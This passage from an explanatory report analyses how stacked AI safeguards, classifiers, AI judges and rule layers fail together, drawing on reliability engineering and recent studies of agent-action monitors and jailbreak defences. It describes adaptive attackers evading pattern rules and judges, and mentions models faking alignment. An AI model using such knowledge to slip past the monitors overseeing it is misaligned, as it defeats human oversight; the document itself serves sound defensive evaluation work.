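
Machine-learning researchers have also studied how defences affect one another. In *SoK* (2023), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan surveyed cases in which a defence against one risk changes a model's exposure to another. For example, adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool by training it on images altered to mislead it. But this also makes it easier for an attacker to work out whether a particular image was in the training data.

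The survey traces many such side effects to overfitting and memorisation. A defence that leads a model to memorise more of its training data tends to help attacks that exploit memorised data. Duddu and colleagues used this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and confirmed both by experiment. Two confirmed predictions are limited evidence, but they are the right kind of evidence for a claim about tendencies.

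One rule of thumb is that two defences will work together if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) offers a better procedure, called Def\Con. It treats two defences as conflicting if the later one removes something the earlier one relies on, or overrides the changes the earlier one made.

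For example, a developer can watermark a model to prove ownership by adding training examples that teach it an unusual response to a secret trigger. This watermark is a backdoor, which is normally a security risk. Adversarial training suppresses backdoors, including the watermark. The rule of thumb misses this conflict because the two defences act at different stages.

Def\Con had a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight combinations from earlier research, compared with 40% for the rule of thumb. On 30 combinations that Duddu and colleagues tested themselves, the scores were 86% and 36%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to combinations that work and combinations that don't, so random guessing would score 50%, which is better than the rule of thumb did on either set. A developer can also apply Def\Con without running any experiments.

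For a safety case, though, Def\Con is limited because it gives only a yes-or-no answer, with no amount, and the right answer can depend on the settings. Duddu and colleagues cite one study in which adversarial training ruined a watermark and another in which a watermark made with larger alterations survived it. Most of the defences Def\Con covers protect against different risks, such as theft of the model and loss of privacy, whereas the assistant's safeguards all guard against the same misuse.

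Both of Def\Con's tests for conflict check whether a later defence undermines an earlier one. In the problem of vague answers, the earlier defence (refusal training) weakens the later one (the output classifier), so Def\Con would seemingly miss the conflict.

Developers can also measure interactions by experiment. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) provide a software library for this in *AMULET* and have extended it to a language model with three billion parameters. However, they focus on how one defence affects other risks, not on how several defences perform together.

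Each of Def\Con's tests compares an earlier defence with a later one, so larger combinations are checked pair by pair. Suppose the assistant's developer adds two safeguards, for a total of seven: a program that reads whole conversations to find tasks split into harmless-looking pieces, and identity checks for people who want advanced security help. Seven safeguards make 21 pairs, which a small team could test. But there are 128 possible on/off configurations, including the one with everything off, and some effects appear only when three or more safeguards are on together.

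For example, suppose the input classifier, the output classifier and the conversation reader each take 0.8 seconds, and the service sends its answer after two seconds whether or not the checks have finished. Any two of them take 1.6 seconds and finish in time, so a developer who tested every pair would find no problem. All three take 2.4 seconds, so the last check never finishes before the answer is sent.

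Statistics on pairs of safeguards can mislead in the same way. Suppose harmful requests fall into four equally large groups. The first group gets past safeguards A, B and C, the second gets past only A, the third only B, and the fourth only C. Each safeguard misses half of all requests, and any two both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. If all three were independent, one request in eight would get past all of them. The actual rate is one in four, because the entire first group gets past all three.

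### Risk models for frontier AI

Some researchers have adapted these methods to estimate the harm that frontier AI might do to society. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues did so in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). As Jackson and colleagues describe the method, assessors work systematically through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace routes from these to possible harms, and record their assumptions and uncertainties along the way. (Wisakanto is also one of the authors of *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which calls the method robust and defensible.)

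To estimate how likely a harm is, the assessors multiply three probabilities: that the dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. As in Anthropic's four-step argument, each probability assumes the step before it. They place the result in a broad band instead of giving an exact figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the bands as spanning orders of magnitude.

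Dependence between safeguards is still a problem when the bands are broad. A stack of safeguards would mostly affect the chance of misuse, so the assessors would have to sum up the whole stack in a single judgement. If they relied on a composed estimate that was twenty times too low, as the assistant's was, they could easily choose the wrong band.

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, published a more quantitative method in December 2025. It has six steps:

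1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, such as a ransomware attack on a small business.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the steps of an attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
3. Estimate all of these without AI, from past incidents and expert review.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much AI could help.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
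6. Combine the estimates by simulation. The computer repeatedly draws a value from each estimate's range and works out the total, which produces a spread of possible annual losses.

The calculation uses a Bayesian network that contains parts of fault and event trees. An AND gate joins steps that an attacker has to complete, and an OR gate joins alternative ways to complete a step. The calculation is meant to produce a statement such as "there is an X% chance that annual damage exceeds $Y".

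The estimates for individual steps have wide ranges. In a ransomware attack without AI, the chance of getting malicious code to run on the victim's machines is most likely 50%, with a range of 20% to 90%. The chance of gaining administrator privileges is most likely 70% (25% to 90%), and the chance of collecting the victim's data is most likely 90% (75% to 95%). All three estimates come with a warning that the source material is weak.

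Taking the low end of all three ranges gives the attacker a 4% chance of completing these steps, while taking the high ends gives 77%. A simulation that drew the three values independently would produce a narrower spread, because it would rarely draw three very low or three very high values together. That narrower spread is justified only if the errors in the three estimates are unrelated. If the experts overrate defenders in general, all three estimates will be too low. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert.

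They also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert and warned him that some might be false. He objected to all three. The false estimate for running malicious code was 85%, and he suggested 60%, closer to the original 50%. This is some evidence that an expert can catch an error of 35 percentage points, but not that anyone can tell 50% from 60%.

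A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on the ransomware scenario. Each had to give about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and revise them after a discussion. Because this takes weeks or months, a language model playing five different experts supplied the estimates for all nine scenarios.

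On the ransomware scenario, where both groups gave estimates, the human experts expected AI to increase total risk by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups gave similar probabilities but differed on quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers. The human estimates were also so skewed that the average lay above the middle half of the distribution, so the expected loss depended heavily on a minority of extreme outcomes. These outcomes became more extreme as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

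In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. The estimate fell in the other two, espionage by the most capable attackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those used for attacks without AI, and narrowing a very lopsided range can lower its average. So the direction of an effect in a model like this can be wrong for reasons unrelated to attackers.

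*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* expresses the belief that the method can support high-confidence claims about overall risk, but the companion study advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet. That advice seems right, because the two groups disagreed by a factor of ten on the one scenario they both assessed. The companion study also makes a good case for publishing the numbers anyway, since experts can then see exactly where they disagree.

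A developer can't copy such a total directly into a safety case, because the scenarios assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, with no refusal training, classifiers or bans. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) builds on the method and adds a single multiplier for how a company releases its model. Ordinary public access counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and releasing the model's weights can count as more than 1. This multiplier doesn't show how the safeguards interact. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that it is also the weakest part of the calculation, since their sources are strongest on the total harm from cybercrime and weakest on how much difference release conditions make. For biological risks, they found the evidence too thin to support any figure.

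### What the models still leave out

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its criticisms come partly from people who build these models, including Malcolm Murray, a co-author.

Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection. But the number of possible correlations grows quickly, from 10 pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten. Each correlation is one more figure to estimate, often from very little data, and in some cases the added uncertainty would outweigh the benefit of including it. Murray and colleagues leave out an obvious correlation, that more people will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed.

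The models also mostly describe one attack path against one fixed set of defences, although attackers and defenders both adapt. Murray and colleagues avoid scenario steps whose outcome would change the attacker's path. This keeps the calculation manageable but leaves out much of what a layered stack does, because risk depends heavily on whether a blocked user gives up or tries something else. Modellers could add time steps or simulate individual attackers and defenders, but this would require many more parameters. The workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep such models up to date.

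More detail can make a model worse. Some participants were sceptical of very detailed models because a long chain of poorly supported estimates can look precise even when small changes in the assumptions greatly change the result. Modellers also can't easily check the result against history, because the catastrophes they are trying to predict haven't happened.

Many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A developer could therefore add up the risk from every scenario in a model, get a total well below the release threshold, and still have no upper bound on the total risk.

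The participants thought the field should build several models with different assumptions and compare them. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but both show that one safeguard reduces it more than another, which would support a comparative claim. But matching results are good evidence only if the models' assumptions could have led to different ones. If all the models assume that the safeguards are independent, their results may all support adding a third classifier that fails on the same requests as the other two.

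## Estimating how often safeguards fail together

A developer can measure a joint miss rate directly by sending harmful requests through the whole stack and counting those that get past every safeguard. The lower the rate, the more requests this takes. To show with 95% confidence that a stack misses fewer than one in 1,000 requests of some kind, the developer needs about 3,000 such requests without a single joint miss. For one in a million, it needs about three million. Multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates takes far fewer tests, but it works only if the safeguards fail independently. If they do, three safeguards that each miss 1% would together miss one in a million, and a few thousand tests could establish the three separate rates. Software engineers learned in the 1980s not to take independence for granted.

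### The arithmetic

Two safeguards fail independently if a request that gets past one is exactly as likely as any other request to get past the second. Their joint miss rate is then p₁p₂, the product of their separate miss rates. In general, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where φ (phi) is the correlation between the two safeguards' misses. It is zero if they fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same requests, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

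In the running example, 34 of the 1,000 test requests (3.4%) got past both the input classifier and the refusal training. If their failures were independent, multiplying their individual miss rates of 10% and 20% would give a joint rate of 2%. The difference corresponds to a φ of about 0.12. A small φ matters far more when the safeguards are good. If two safeguards each miss one request in 1,000 and φ is 0.1, they jointly miss about 101 requests in a million, compared with one in a million if they were independent.

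Even without knowing φ, the developer could use the input classifier's 10% miss rate as an upper bound on the joint miss rate, because on a fixed set of cases the joint miss rate can never exceed the smallest single miss rate. This holds for any number of safeguards and any amount of correlation.

The bound requires separate miss rates that come from the same cases, which is easy to overlook. The output classifier's 5% might seem to give a tighter bound, but the developer measured it on a different set of cases, so the bound for the 1,000 requests stays at 10%. (For other requests like these, the developer also has to allow for sampling error, which raises it to about 12%.)

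### Cases that are hard for every safeguard

Safeguards can miss the same cases even when different people built them and they share no parts. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes a majority vote of the outputs, but their explanation applies well beyond such systems.

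In their model, each input has a difficulty, which is the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Now pick two programmers at random who have never spoken to each other. If an input has a difficulty of 30%, the chance that both programs fail on it is 30% of 30%, or 9%. For any one input, then, multiplication is correct. The trouble comes from averaging over inputs of different difficulty, because the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average. The gap between them is the variance of the difficulty:

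joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

The two programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The effect can be very large. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to catch and each safeguard misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each safeguard misses 82% of those. Each safeguard then misses 10% of all harmful requests.

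| Number of safeguards | Joint miss rate | Joint miss rate if they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4% | One in ten billion |

The second safeguard adds so little because 82% of the requests that get past the first are hard, compared with only 10% of all requests. Getting the joint miss rate below 0.1% would take 24 safeguards.

Improving the safeguards on easy requests hardly reduces how often they fail together. If engineers eliminate every miss on easy requests, each safeguard's miss rate falls from 10% to 8.2%, but two safeguards still both miss 6.7% of requests, which is now ten times what multiplying their miss rates predicts. A low miss rate is therefore no evidence of independence, as Eckhardt and Lee also note.

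They gave an example with majority voting, using a distribution of difficulty that they thought plausible for critical software. Each program failed on one input in 5,000, and they wanted the system to fail on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if failures were independent, but with varying difficulty it took 17. They had no data on how difficulty really varies, so the figure of 17 is only an illustration.

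The Bayesian network in the running example corrected for varying difficulty by treating uncovered languages as a separate group. This correction assumes that the safeguards fail independently within each group, which is doubtful for two classifiers built on the same small language model.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

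Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the students had made the same mistake. For example, the program has to check whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student overlooked the same case in which they do. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, all of which the first also failed, so their joint failures from this mistake were as frequent as the bound allows. Using students from two universities didn't help either, since every shared fault Knight and Leveson had found by then occurred in programs from both.

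The experiment covered one small problem, and the longest program had about 1,000 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only the hypothesis that versions fail independently. They concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that extra versions are useless.

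Writing a program several times used to cost too much for most purposes. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made it cheap enough that people are experimenting with it again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found that the resulting programs often failed together, so the old problem seems to have come back too.

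### Correcting for common causes

Engineers often account for joint failure in redundant hardware with a single number, the beta factor. It is the probability that the cause of one component's failure also disables its duplicates. If a pump fails on one demand in 1,000 and its beta factor is 10%, a pair of pumps will fail together on at least one demand in 10,000. Adding a third or fourth pump of the same kind doesn't lower that minimum, because the common cause disables all of them.

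In the example of easy and hard requests, a beta factor of about two-thirds reproduces the joint miss rate of 6.8% for two safeguards. For three, the same beta factor predicts 6.7%, but the true rate is 5.5%. The beta factor errs on the safe side here because it gives almost no credit for a third safeguard, which still catches some of the hard requests.

The right value for the beta factor is hard to find. Hardware engineers can draw on the failure records of similar equipment and on published checklists. AI developers have little of either, and a classifier's weaknesses may change each time somebody retrains it. For now, a developer would mostly have to measure the beta factor by testing the safeguards together, and that test would give the joint miss rate anyway.

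### Safeguards that fail in different places

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are hard for every team. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended their model to programs developed by deliberately different methods, where an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. The joint failure rate is then the product of the two separate rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties, which measures how much the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. This covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

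If, with the earlier numbers, 10% of requests are hard for only the first safeguard and a different 10% are hard for only the second, each safeguard still misses 10% overall. Only 0.36% of requests would get past both, compared with 1% if the safeguards were independent and 6.8% if the same requests were hard for both. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same results in all three cases.

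Few developers can count on a negative covariance. If some feature makes requests harder for both safeguards, such as a rare language or technical jargon, the covariance can't be negative. Ghanem argues that buying a classifier from another company is a poor guide to independence, since two companies may train their models on much of the same public data. On this view, developers have to measure independence for each pair of safeguards.

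Human reviewers can also lose their independence from other safeguards. If the assistant's reviewers see a classifier's score before they read a conversation, a confident low score may make them less careful. A developer could reduce this by hiding the score until the reviewer has decided, though that would slow down a team that already has a backlog.

There is a fair amount of evidence that diversity helps. Airbus has used diverse software in its flight controls for decades, and Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, knew of no critical failure where Airbus had used it. But it is hard to predict how much diversity helps in a particular system. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence of some benefit but no agreement on its extent. Until a developer has tested its own stack,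 experience with diverse software supports only the claim that diversity tends to help.

### When multiplication is legitimate

Littlewood and Rushby identified a case in which multiplying probabilities gives a valid upper bound without assuming that failures are independent. One of them had helped assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and might have no design faults.

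For the simple system, the useful number is therefore the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that could ever make it fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand, and the simple one can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Whether the simple system is imperfect is a fact about its design, and this fact is the same for every demand. If assessors already know the complex system's failure rate, learning that it failed on a particular demand tells them nothing more about the simple system's design.
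3. The probability that the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect is therefore the product of the two probabilities, and the chance of a joint failure can't be higher than that.

Suppose assessors gave the hard-wired system a 1% chance of being imperfect. The chance that both systems fail on a demand would then be at most one in 100,000. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes an imperfect hard-wired system fails every time the other does.

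The multiplication is valid if the two probabilities are known, but in practice assessors are uncertain about both, and their uncertainties may be related. Suppose they consider two cases equally likely. In the first, the probabilities are 0.1% and 1%. In the second, standards were poor throughout the project and the probabilities are 1% and 10%. Multiplying the average of each probability gives 0.030%, but the correct method is to multiply within each case and then average, which gives 0.051%. Littlewood and Rushby show how to calculate a conservative bound that allows for related uncertainties, using estimates of only three quantities.

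This result is of little use for two classifiers. No classifier is perfect, so the probability of imperfection is 100%, and multiplying by it leaves the other classifier's miss rate unchanged. The result could be useful where one safeguard is simple enough to verify. Suppose an AI agent accesses a company's database through a read-only login, and a classifier also screens its commands and misses 1% of those that would delete data. If engineers are justifiably 99% sure that the read-only restriction works, the chance that such a command succeeds is at most one in 10,000. That figure would no longer hold if someone found a kind of command that the classifier misses more often.

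### Rules and AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, October 2026) is the closest test of these ideas on current AI safeguards. When an AI agent proposes an action, such as running a command or changing a file, a developer can have other software check it first. Yang ran five such checks on the same 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check was a rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns. The other four were AI judges, general-purpose models that read the action and return a verdict: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

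The Haiku and Opus judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If they failed independently, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time. Both actually missed 29 actions, or 5.2%, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.43. The rule layer, a list of patterns, missed 13.4% by itself, more than either judge. However, the rule layer and the Opus judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. Replacing the Haiku judge with the rule layer would therefore have cut the joint misses by about three-quarters.

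#### Counting equivalent layers

To compare stacks whose safeguards have different miss rates, Yang calculates how many independent layers each stack is worth:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. The imaginary assistant's three safeguards miss 10%, 20% and 5%, which have a geometric mean of 10%. Two independent layers with that miss rate would together miss 1%. The assistant's three safeguards together miss 2%, so they are equivalent to about 1.7 independent layers.

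If safeguards overlap completely but have different miss rates, the stack counts as more than one layer, because the best safeguard's miss rate is lower than the geometric mean. The count under complete overlap is the minimum for that stack, and a result means little without it.

| Stack | Equivalent layers | Minimum, if misses overlapped completely |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
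| Three Claude judges | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

By this measure, four judges were worth less than one judge combined with a list of patterns. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets of actions, and that judge and GPT-5.5 were together worth 1.26 layers.

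Part of the overlap between judges comes from actions that are hard for all of them, as Eckhardt and Lee would expect. Yang estimated this part at 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty was measured and what counted as a miss. The rest might reflect something the judges share, or kinds of difficulty that the measure didn't capture.

The count also doesn't measure how good the layers are, and a layer's own accuracy turned out to be a poor guide to how much protection it adds. Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rule layer, which lowered its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The new patterns caught none of the dangerous actions that had been getting past any group of three judges, because the judges already handled what the patterns caught.

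#### What counts as a catch

The checks could also return a verdict of "review", which passes the decision to a person. This verdict counts as a catch in the 10.5% and 5.2% figures but as a miss in the table of equivalent layers. The choice matters most for GPT-5.5, which returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Counting those as catches lowers its miss rate from 9.8%, which is typical of the judges, to 1.4%, by far the lowest.

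Five of Yang's conclusions changed depending on whether escalations counted as catches, and counting them always favoured the judge that escalated most. For example, adding GPT-5.5 to the other three judges appeared to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but eight of those catches were requests for review.

The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show which scoring is right. In a real stack, the right scoring depends on whether the action waits for a decision and whether somebody decides well. A safety case that counts escalations as catches therefore depends on its reviewers having time to read them, and the assistant's reviewers were falling behind by 100 conversations a day.

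#### Actions from outside the rules' home ground

The 1,119 actions came from three sets. The rule layer missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of the first two, but developers had tuned the rules on the first set and patched them after failures on the second. The third set covered subjects that the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and databases, and there the rule layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions.

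If two layers fail independently, adding one that misses half of all dangerous actions can at best halve the other's misses. Yang made 12 comparisons between a stack with rules and one with only judges, counting escalations as misses. The stack with rules was significantly better in all 12 on the second set, but in only one on the third. A comparative claim based on the second set would have been well supported there but mostly wrong for the third.

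Yang also tested the checks on 598 risky command-line snippets collected by another research team, and every check missed most of them. The rule layer and the judges, which had been close to independent before, were now about halfway between independence and complete overlap.

#### The wrong model

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but the service used the older Opus 4.8 for 50 of that judge's 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the substitution was visible only in the model name recorded with each reply. The older model judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the third set and 32% in the first, so the change of model could explain part of any difference between those sets' results.

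Yang later repeated the tests with fixed versions, and the individual miss rates changed considerably. The Sonnet judge missed 95 dangerous actions in the main test, which used Sonnet 5, and 21 in the repeat, which used Sonnet 4.6. But the judges' misses still overlapped heavily with one another and hardly at all with those of the rules. In this study, the pattern of dependence was more stable than the miss rates. That stability supports tendency claims, but the change in miss rates makes point claims less reliable.

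#### How far to trust the result

The rule layer and the judges may not be independent even on the main set. The 1.3% joint miss rate comes from seven jointly missed actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. None of the four pairs of rules and judge met the standard for independence that Yang had set before collecting the new data. The report concludes that the tests detected no dependence but did not establish independence.

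Yang also developed the software that contains the rule layer, and all three main sets came from the same project. Yang is unusually open about such weaknesses and lists seven conclusions that were withdrawn during the work. Other researchers would still need to repeat the work with different rules and actions.

The biggest gap is that no attacker adapted to the checks. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it. Alotaibi and colleagues, whose work Yang cites, tested a stack of jailbreak defences against an adaptive attacker, and all 15 pairs of defences they could measure tended to fail together.

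### Shared weaknesses in alignment

Developers also combine several techniques for training a model to behave as intended, and nobody can yet measure how often those techniques would fail together in a highly capable model. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) instead reasoned about which of seven conditions might make each of seven techniques fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies now train models. In the first, people rate the model's answers and training rewards the highly rated ones. In the second, an AI model gives the ratings. In the third, a weaker system supervises the training of a stronger one. Dung and Mai judge that five conditions threaten all three:

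- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- The model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development.
- Further training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer turns out to be not much easier than producing one.
- The model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

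Stacking these three techniques might therefore add much less protection than their number suggests. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with representation engineering, where developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. In their table, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. (Their discussion is less consistent. It treats early deception as the only threat to representation engineering, although their own analysis of the technique calls dangerous generalisation a key failure mode.)

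Dung and Mai describe the analysis as highly exploratory. A shared weakness in their table means that two techniques could fail under the same condition. The table doesn't show how likely that condition is or how often both techniques would fail if it arose, so it doesn't provide enough information to estimate φ or a beta factor. A reviewer could still use it to object to a safety case that treats the three common techniques as three separate layers.

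### What a developer can claim

For the imaginary assistant, the strongest available claim depends on which tests the developer has run.

| Evidence | Claim about the 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|
| Separate miss rates for the input classifier and refusal training | The stack misses at most 10%. |
| Joint misses for those two safeguards | The stack misses at most 3.4%. |
| Joint misses for all three safeguards | The stack misses 2%. |
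| Separate miss rates for all three, multiplied | None, unless the developer can show that the safeguards fail independently. |

The same logic applies to the second row as to the first. Any request that gets past all three safeguards has also got past each pair of them, so the joint miss rate for any pair is an upper bound on the joint miss rate for all three. Testing one well-chosen pair can therefore give a much tighter bound than testing each safeguard separately.

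The product in the last row, 0.1%, is too low if the safeguards tend to miss the same requests and too high if they tend to miss different ones, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Once the developer has the combined result, the product is still useful for comparison, because a combined failure rate far above it is a sign that the safeguards share a weakness.

When choosing what to add next, the developer can rely on a tendency claim: a safeguard that works differently from the existing ones will usually reduce joint misses more than another of the same kind, if it is good at catching the requests in question. That condition is essential, as the rule layer's 52.9% miss rate shows. To make a comparative claim about two particular stacks, the developer still needs to test both, and to retest them when the mix of requests changes.

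Low joint miss rates remain the hardest to support. None of the 129 dangerous actions in Yang's first set got past both the rule layer and a judge, but that result is still compatible with a joint miss rate of about 2%. To claim a rate of 0.1% on similar actions, a developer would need more than 20 times as many tests, or an argument like Littlewood and Rushby's for a safeguard that may be perfect.

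## Testing the assembled system

The input classifier's 10% miss rate is an upper bound on the miss rate of the assistant's whole stack only because that classifier works the same way in the stack as it does alone. Few safeguards do, as the output classifier's trouble with vague answers shows. The only way to find out how the stack performs is to assemble it and test it.

### Order and side effects

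If every safeguard only passes or blocks a message, and all of them check the same raw text, their order doesn't change what gets through. It affects only cost and speed, so developers usually run the cheapest checks first. Order matters for safety when one safeguard changes what a later one receives.

Suppose the assistant's developer adds a program that translates every message into English, hoping to fix the misses in uncovered languages. Running it before the input classifier could help all three safeguards, but running it afterward would leave the input classifier's misses unchanged. In either position, the translator might also do damage, for example by turning a crude request into polite, professional English that looks like maintenance work. The developer can't determine the net effect by testing the translator and the classifiers separately.

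Combining safeguards can also break a component. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes tests of four defences for AI agents that store information in a memory, where an attacker might plant false entries. When the researchers wrapped all four around one another, the component that ranks retrieved entries could no longer reach the memory and failed on every question. The bug caused a crash, so they fixed it before the runs they reported. They note that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. That risk is greater when several other safeguards are working, because they may stop the attacks that the failed one misses, and the overall result may hardly change.

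### Seven safeguards on two older models

The most thorough published comparison of composed and measured results comes from two researchers in Saudi Arabia, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around a language model, in this order:

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks messages that contain very improbable text |
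| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks messages with unusual surface patterns, without using a model |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the model's internal activity, about halfway through the network |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same near the start of the network |
| Guard model | A separate AI model that classifies both messages and answers |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds instructions that make the model readier to refuse |
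| Perturbation aggregator | Sends the model four slightly garbled copies of the message and goes with the majority response |

The first five only pass or block. The last two change how the model answers.

Most of the tests used Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that refuses relatively little. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because they needed failures in order to study how safeguards fail together. They repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses far more readily. An automated attacker, which was told which safeguards were in place, tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours listed in a public benchmark. They ran the whole attack three times with different random seeds, giving 300 attempts per configuration. An attempt counted as a breach if it ended in an answer that an AI grader judged harmful.

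### Three things that "failing together" can mean

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that earlier work had often confused:

- whether two safeguards are vulnerable on the same harmful behaviours, when the attacker tailors its prompts to each safeguard separately;
- whether two safeguards miss the same prompts, when both receive identical ones;
- how often an attacker breaches the whole stack, when it attacks the assembled system.

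Two safeguards can be vulnerable on the same behaviour without failing on the same inputs. For example, one wording of a request for help with breaking into a network might get past the assistant's input classifier, and another wording might get past its output classifier. The stack would still stop both wordings. Alotaibi and Ahmed concede that an earlier version of their study described defences as failing on the same inputs, although each defence had faced different ones.

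#### Vulnerable on the same behaviours

When the attacker targeted each safeguard separately, the safeguards seemed to share many weaknesses. The correlation φ between breaches ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 in the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model.

The control undermines that conclusion. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguards, and the correlation between the results of two runs averaged 0.62. Only five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, while the three correlations behind it differed by as much as 0.094. The results for two different safeguards were therefore about as correlated as the results of two runs with no safeguards.

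Most of the agreement between safeguards arose because some behaviours are much easier to elicit than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour occurred with no safeguard present, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of varying difficulty in 1985. The safeguards aren't independent, but a developer can't use the experiment to claim that one pair shares more blind spots than another.

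#### Missing the same prompts

Every safeguard received the same 800 attack prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so their results matched the bare model's exactly. They also had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other, which could be mistaken for a perfect shared weakness. The token-anomaly statistic blocked seven prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30, so four of the seven safeguards contributed almost nothing against this attacker, while the guard model blocked 786.

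On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%), but nearly all of those would have failed against the bare model anyway. The probe's results had a correlation of 0.965 with the bare model's. A block rate therefore isn't evidence of protection unless somebody has also tested the same prompts on the model with no safeguards.

#### Breaching the whole stack

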